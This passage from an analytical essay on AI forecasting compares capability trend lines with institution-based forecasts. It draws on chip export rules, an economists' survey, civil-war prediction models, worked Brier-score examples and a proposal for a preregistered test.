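A new US rule allows a cleaner test of the controls. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the United States has required licences since 19 November 2026 for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to such data centres.

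Suppose a lab is three months behind the frontier each time it releases a model, and the frontier advances steadily. If the lab releases a model every six months, it falls nine months behind before the next release and averages six months behind. If it releases one every year, it falls 15 months behind and averages nine. The gap for China as a whole would grow less, because other Chinese labs would release models in between.

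Extending the recent trend gives a gap of three months or less at the end of 2027, but someone who trusts the rule would expect the gap to widen. Raschka's measurement can serve as a baseline because it came two weeks after the rule took effect.

The forecast also depends on whether Washington keeps the rule. In April 2025 it restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip, and about three months later it agreed to allow them again. Suppose the chance of a gap of more than six months is 60 percent if the rule lasts and 20 percent if it doesn't. If the rule has an even chance of lasting, the overall chance is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 40 percent. A forecaster who is right about how chips affect capability could therefore still make a bad forecast by misjudging American politics.

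## Do institutional forecasts beat trend lines in a fair test?

Nobody has yet scored institutional forecasts and capability trend lines on the same set of AI questions, so neither method has been shown to be more accurate. The closest attempt to separate them is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey about what would happen to the American economy at different levels of AI capability. Its respondents disagreed far more about what capable AI would do to the economy than about how capable AI would become, but the survey doesn't show which of them were right.

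### Forecasts for three levels of capability

The survey covered 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. It described three states that AI might reach by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all freelance software jobs that take up to five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid scenario, no freelance programmer can outperform AI, and AI can do years of research in months or days.

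Respondents gave each scenario a probability based only on what AI could do, not on whether anyone used it. They then forecast the economy in each scenario. The scenario probabilities are P(c) in the formula for combining the two kinds of forecast, and the economic forecasts are the conditional term.

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. Their median forecast for economic growth in the five years to 2050 was 2.5 percent a year overall and 3.5 percent in the rapid scenario. The AI specialists' forecasts were 3.0 percent overall and 5.3 percent in the rapid scenario.

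Two economists can forecast different growth rates because they disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is or about how much it would raise growth. Suppose both expect 4 percent growth with rapid progress and 2 percent without it, but one gives rapid progress a 40 percent chance and the other 10 percent. Their overall forecasts are 2.8 and 2.2 percent. Now suppose both give rapid progress a 20 percent chance and expect 2 percent growth without it, but one expects 7 percent growth with it and the other 3 percent. Their overall forecasts are 3.0 and 2.2 percent.

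The survey separates these cases with a variance decomposition:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | R, I)] + E[Var(E[Y | R, I] | R)] + Var(E[Y | R])

Y is the outcome, such as growth. R records whether progress is rapid, with the slow and moderate scenarios merged into one. I is a forecaster picked at random. The first term is each forecaster's own uncertainty within a scenario. The second is how far forecasters' expectations differ within the same scenario, which is disagreement about the economy. The third is how far expectations differ between scenarios. Part of this third term, Δ² × Var(p), comes from forecasters giving rapid progress different probabilities. Here p is a forecaster's probability of rapid progress, and Δ is the gap in expected outcome between the scenarios.

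The table gives each part as a percentage of the total variance in forecasts for 2050. "Participation" is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

| Group and outcome | Own uncertainty within a scenario | Disagreement about the economy | Own uncertainty about the scenario | Disagreement about capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, growth | 75.3 | 19.4 | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| AI specialists, growth | 65.1 | 31.1 | 3.3 | 0.4 |
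| Superforecasters, growth | 78.3 | 18.2 | 3.1 | 0.3 |
| Economists, participation | 56.7 | 39.7 | 3.5 | 0.2 |
| AI specialists, participation | 34.0 | 61.7 | 3.6 | 0.7 |
| Superforecasters, participation | 71.8 | 25.4 | 2.5 | 0.2 |

Disagreement about the economy accounts for about 98 percent of economists' disagreement over growth. Most of the variance, though, comes from individual forecasters being very unsure of their own answers, not from disagreement among them.

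Merging the slow and moderate scenarios biases the result somewhat. Economists disagreed most about the probability of the slow scenario, which a quarter of them put at 17 percent or less and another quarter at 60 percent or more. The decomposition counts the effect of this disagreement as disagreement about the economy rather than about capabilities. But economists' median growth forecasts for the two scenarios differ by only 0.8 points, so a rough calculation suggests that only one or two of the 19.4 percentage points should be attributed to capabilities instead.

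A more serious limitation is that the result depends on the economists' shared belief about how much rapid progress would affect growth. Their answers imply that it would add about 1.4 points to annual growth. If they had expected it to add 10 points, the variance from disagreement about capability would have been nearly fifty times as large, and close to the variance from disagreement about the economy. The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree mainly about AI capability, and that may be true of a wider group that includes people who expect explosive growth.

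Forecasters can also disagree about the conditional term without disagreeing about institutions. Economists most often explained their modest growth forecasts by saying that new technology spreads slowly and unevenly. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

### Disagreement is not accuracy

The disagreement columns show how much the economists' forecasts differ, which doesn't tell us whether they are accurate. The growth forecasts can't be scored until 2030 at the earliest, but one part of the survey already looks too cautious. The slow scenario's software standard, doing half of all eight-hour software jobs, roughly matches a METR time horizon of eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had passed that by February 2026, the month the survey closed. METR's tasks are tidier than freelance work, and the scenarios also cover robots and novels, so this doesn't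 rule out the slow scenario, but it suggests that AI was close to the scenario's software standard almost five years early.

In an expert panel that answered a shorter version of the survey that February, the median economist gave rapid AI progress a 20 percent chance, compared with 10 percent in the main survey. The median growth forecast for 2030 was 2.5 percent in both. The panels contained different people, but the comparison fits the decomposition, since economists who expect faster AI progress don't expect much faster growth.

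Survey respondents also estimated how likely the United States was to adopt each of six policies, or a similar one, by the end of 2026. These forecasts are nearly ready to score.

| Policy | Economists' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining for workers at risk of automation | 10% | 3.5% |
| More generous unemployment insurance for them | 10% | 1% |
| A universal basic income of $1,000 a month | 0.4% | 0.1% |
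| A federal "Manhattan Project" for AI | 15% | 5% |
| A tax on electricity used for AI | 6.6% | 1% |
| A guaranteed federal job | 0.8% | 0% |

By early December the United States appeared to have adopted none of these policies. If that holds until the new year, the Brier scores will be 0.001 for the superforecasters, 0.016 for the economists, 0.024 for the AI specialists and 0.050 for the public. A capability trend line gives no probability for any of the policies. Someone who knew how rarely Congress creates a new tax or benefit would have scored very well, but so would someone who always forecasts no change. The scores are therefore weak evidence that institutional knowledge improves forecasts.

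One of the six shows how much a score can depend on a question's wording. In November 2025, while the survey was open, President Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, which uses the national laboratories' data and supercomputers for AI research. In the order, he compared it with the Manhattan Project. An executive order cannot appropriate money, and the version described in the survey would cost about $120 billion a year, so the panel of economists that judges the question would probably answer no. If the panel answered yes, the superforecasters would drop from first to last of the four groups, with a score of 0.30.

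### What political scientists found

Political scientists have tested this kind of prediction for much longer, on wars and coups. Goldstone and colleagues (2010), in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, studied outbreaks of civil war and collapses of democracy between 1955 and 2003. Their model used only four facts about a country: its regime type, its infant mortality, whether its neighbours were at war, and whether the state discriminated against minorities. It was more than 80 percent accurate at distinguishing, two years ahead, countries that became unstable from those that stayed stable.

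Regime type, an institutional variable, was the strongest predictor, ahead of economic conditions, population and geography. Partial democracies split between hostile factions had the highest risk. This is probably the best evidence from any field that a few institutional facts can forecast important events.

But 80 percent accuracy is less useful than it sounds when events are rare. Suppose 3 of 160 countries become unstable in a given year, and the model correctly classifies 80 percent of both the unstable and the stable countries. It will correctly flag two or three countries and raise about 31 false alarms. A flagged country then has only about a 7 percent chance of instability, though that is nearly four times the average.

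Goldstone and colleagues also compared each outbreak with stable countries in the same year. This removes the effect of anything that raised risk everywhere that year, such as a world recession or the end of the Cold War. The model was therefore trained to identify which countries were at risk, with little information about which years were more dangerous.

In the same year, Ward, Greenhill and Bakke published much less encouraging results in *The Perils of Policy by P-value*, which re-examined two of the most influential statistical models of civil war. When a predicted probability above 50 percent counted as a forecast of war, one of the models predicted none of the outbreaks in the data used to build it. That cutoff is harsh for rare events, so they also removed the variables one at a time and measured how much less accurate the predictions became. Several statistically significant variables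 contributed almost nothing, and most of the predictive power came from national income and population.

A variable can be statistically significant but nearly useless for forecasting, because significance depends on the amount of data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weak court system raises a country's yearly risk of war from 1.5 to 2.5 percent, and that a researcher has 3,000 yearly observations of countries with strong courts and 3,000 of countries with weak ones. The expected counts are 45 and 75 wars, and a difference that large would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time. Yet a forecaster who knows about the courts would improve her Brier score by only about 0.1 percent over one who forecasts 2 percent for every country.

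The same could easily happen with AI. In *The Jagged Global Economy*, income and white-collar work already account for most of the differences between countries, so an institutional variable could be statistically significant but barely change the forecasts.

### A worked example of "where" and "when"

Suppose four countries can all buy the same X-ray model. Two approve medical software quickly and two slowly. For each country and each year from 2027 to 2030, the question is whether at least half of the hospitals will be using the model at year's end. All the data are invented.

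| Forecast | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend only, all countries | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Institutions only, quick approval | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Institutions only, slow approval | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Combined, quick approval | 20% | 49% | 69% | 84% |
| Combined, slow approval | 4% | 14% | 27% | 47% |

The combined forecast uses odds, which are the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. It multiplies the trend forecaster's odds by the institutional forecaster's odds and divides by the odds for an average question. Both forecasters average 40 percent, so the odds for an average question are 0.667. For a quick country in 2029, the combined odds are 1 × 1.5 ÷ 0.667 = 2.25, which is a probability of 69 percent.

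As it turns out, one quick country reaches the mark in 2028 and the other in 2029. One slow country reaches it in 2030, and the other does not reach it. The Brier scores are as follows.

| Forecast | Where: all four countries in 2029 | When: the second quick country, 2027 to 2030 | All 16 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend only | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Institutions only | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Combined | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

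The institutional forecaster does much better on questions about where the model will spread, while the trend forecaster has a similar lead on questions about when. They nearly tie over all 16 questions, so which one comes out ahead depends on the mix of questions.

Combining forecasts can make the score worse. If the forecaster had misclassified one quick country as slow and one slow country as quick, the combined score on the "where" questions would have been 0.59, worse than the 0.50 the trend forecaster got by treating every country alike.

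### Objections to forecasting from institutions

Institutions respond to capability. Britain set up its AI taskforce months after ChatGPT appeared, so a researcher who finds that countries with such bodies use AI more carefully may have the order of events backwards. Economists call this endogeneity. It does more damage to claims about causes than to forecasts, since a falling barometer predicts rain without producing it. One remedy is to measure institutions before the period in question. Another is to give them their own term:

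P(outcome) = Σ_c Σ_i P(outcome | c, i) × P(i | c) × P(c)

Here i is a possible state of the institutions, and P(i | c) is the chance of that state if AI reaches capability level c. The extra term requires the forecaster to estimate how likely the law is to change in response to an impressive model.

Forecasting from institutions also requires forecasting the institutions themselves. If a rule has a 10 percent chance of changing each year, it has a 90 percent chance of lasting one year, 59 percent of lasting five and 35 percent of lasting ten. Trend lines have the same problem, because their slopes change too. Institutional forecasters can assume that today's rules will last, as trend forecasters assume today's slope will, and the scores will show how quickly that assumption fails.

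Small samples, such as the nine graded labs, are harder to deal with. Researchers can study hospitals or firms instead of countries, but hospitals in the same country share its laws. The usual correction for the effective number of observations is:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

n is the total number of hospitals, m is the number per country, and ρ is how strongly hospitals in the same country resemble one another. With 40 hospitals in each of 30 countries and a ρ of 0.3, the 1,200 hospitals are worth only about 94 independent ones for testing a national rule. More countries would help much more than additional hospitals.

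Researchers can also choose their institutional measures after seeing the results. Someone who tries 20 useless variables at the usual 5 percent threshold has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one that looks significant. An index can also contain the outcome it is supposed to predict. The political scientist James Vreeland showed in 2008 that part of a popular democracy index took political violence into account, so using it to predict civil war was partly circular. AI governance scores could have a similar problem if scorers award points to countries already known for using AI. Researchers can prevent the first problem by fixing the variables in advance, and they can catch the second by checking how the index was made.

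Finally, critics say that slow variables can show who will lead but not when anything will happen. The worked example and the design of Goldstone's study both support this criticism. But some institutional events have dates set in advance, such as when a law starts to apply, a director's term ends, or a contract expires. Four of the six dates for rules and powers in the EU's AI Act held, and no capability trend line could have supplied them.

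### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast can show what a forecaster thinks an institution would change, but it is easy to misread. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) separates conditional questions from causal ones, using an election as an example. People might expect a weak economy after the Democrats win because a weak economy helped them win.

The same mistake is possible with the hospitals in country B. Suppose the next X-ray model is equally likely to be excellent or mediocre. The insurer changes its payment rule 80 percent of the time if the model is excellent and 20 percent if it is mediocre. The table gives invented chances that half of the hospitals then use the model.

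| Model | Rule changes | Rule stays |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 70% | 40% |
| Mediocre | 30% | 10% |

The chance of wide use is 62 percent if the rule changes and 16 percent if it stays, a gap of 46 points. But changing the rule raises the chance by only 30 points for an excellent model and 20 for a mediocre one, or 25 on average. The rest of the gap arises because the insurer tends to change the rule when the model is good. Someone who only wants to predict hospital use can rely on the 62 percent, but a minister deciding whether to change the rule needs the average effect of 25 points.

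Asking separate questions for each combination of model and rule would solve this in principle, but ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for human forecasters. Alexander points out that AI forecasters could answer them all with some computing power. He reports that these systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions.

About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI forecasters and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions but expected them to improve gradually.

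Nobody can replay history to check a causal forecast, so the institute is using *Freeciv*, a computer game about building a civilisation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows. This could show whether AI forecasters can tell causes from correlations, but a forecaster that understands the game's rules may not understand a real institution such as a health insurer.

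### Attempts to combine the two methods

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* comes closest to including both terms in one exercise. Respondents estimated how each of the six policies would change growth and labour force participation, first overall and then with rapid AI progress. The median economist expected a job guarantee to raise participation in 2030 by 1 percentage point overall and by 2 points with rapid progress. For the federal AI project, the expected gain in annual growth was 0.3 points overall and 0.2 with rapid progress. So respondents thought the effect of a policy depended on capability, as the formula allows.

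These answers will probably never be scored, because each assumes that the United States adopts exactly one of the policies by the end of 2026. Even if it did, nobody could observe the economy without that policy. The exercise also covers only laws meant to manage AI's economic effects, not regulators' staff, lab ownership or visa rules.

The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues surveys forecasting methods but doesn't test a combined one. They treat forecasts mainly as scenarios to prepare for, and argue that planners should choose plausible and demanding scenarios instead of debating exact probabilities. That is sensible advice for a defence ministry, but it doesn't produce forecasts that can be scored. They also recommend watching for events that should change a plan, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own or automating more than half of AI research. Both examples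 track AI's progress, but an institutional change, such as a regulator losing half its staff, could matter just as much for deployment.

Sarma and colleagues want outsiders to test influential AI forecasting models as critically as other scientists test climate models, and they want forecasting bodies to be independent of the organisations they forecast. They would bring in econometricians, cognitive scientists, historians of technology and specialists in complex systems. The list omits political scientists, even though they have already made and corrected many of the mistakes that institutional forecasters of AI are likely to make.

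AI forecasters may eventually make combined forecasts easy to produce, but they seem to underestimate AI capability, as human forecasters do. Alexander reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, which it seems to have done in September. An AI forecaster that could accurately predict how hospitals and insurers behave would still be wrong about adoption if it underestimated the next X-ray model.

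### A test that could start now

A team could register a fair test before Microsoft publishes its adoption figures for the end of 2026. It would deposit its forecasts, data and code with a public registry so nobody could change them later. The test should include questions that favour each method.

| Question | What it tests |
|---|---|
| In each of 60 pairs of countries with similar income and AI use, which gains more by the end of 2027? | Where |
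| In which quarter does Microsoft's world figure first pass 25 percent? | When |
| Do the EU's rules for high-risk uses apply in December 2027, as now planned? | When, with a date set by law |
| Are the best downloadable Chinese models more than six months behind the frontier at the end of 2027? | Both |

Matching the countries on income and current use removes the easiest predictors of the answer. The team should limit itself to about four institutional variables, as Goldstone's group did, and use values recorded before the registration date. For the adoption questions, those might be the time a regulator takes to approve an AI product, the share of workers in employer training, the quality of management, and whether public bodies may buy AI services from abroad. The trend forecaster would get test scores in each country's main language, so that it could take account of better performance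 in Korean or Japanese.

The test would score three forecasts on every question: one based on trends, one based on institutions, and one that combines both using a formula fixed in advance. They would also have to beat a forecast of no change and a straight line through past adoption. The team should publish separate scores for "where" and "when".

The test would take several years. Suppose the combined forecast improves the Brier score by an average of 0.05 per question, with a standard deviation of 0.3 across questions. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that improvement at the usual 5 percent threshold, the team would need (2.8 × 0.3 / 0.05)², or about 280 independent questions. At sixty pairs a year, that would take nearly five years. Adding outcomes such as hospital use or government purchases would shorten the test, but by less than the number of added questions suggests, because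 a country that is ahead on one outcome is often ahead on the others.

For conditional questions, the team should register a forecast for each branch. For example, it could forecast the Chinese gap if Washington keeps its rule on rented chips through 2027, and again if Washington drops the rule. The team can score only the forecast whose branch happens, so it would need many pairs. The most informative pairs would be those where chance decides the branch, as in a visa lottery or when a health service draws lots to decide which hospitals get a new payment rule first.
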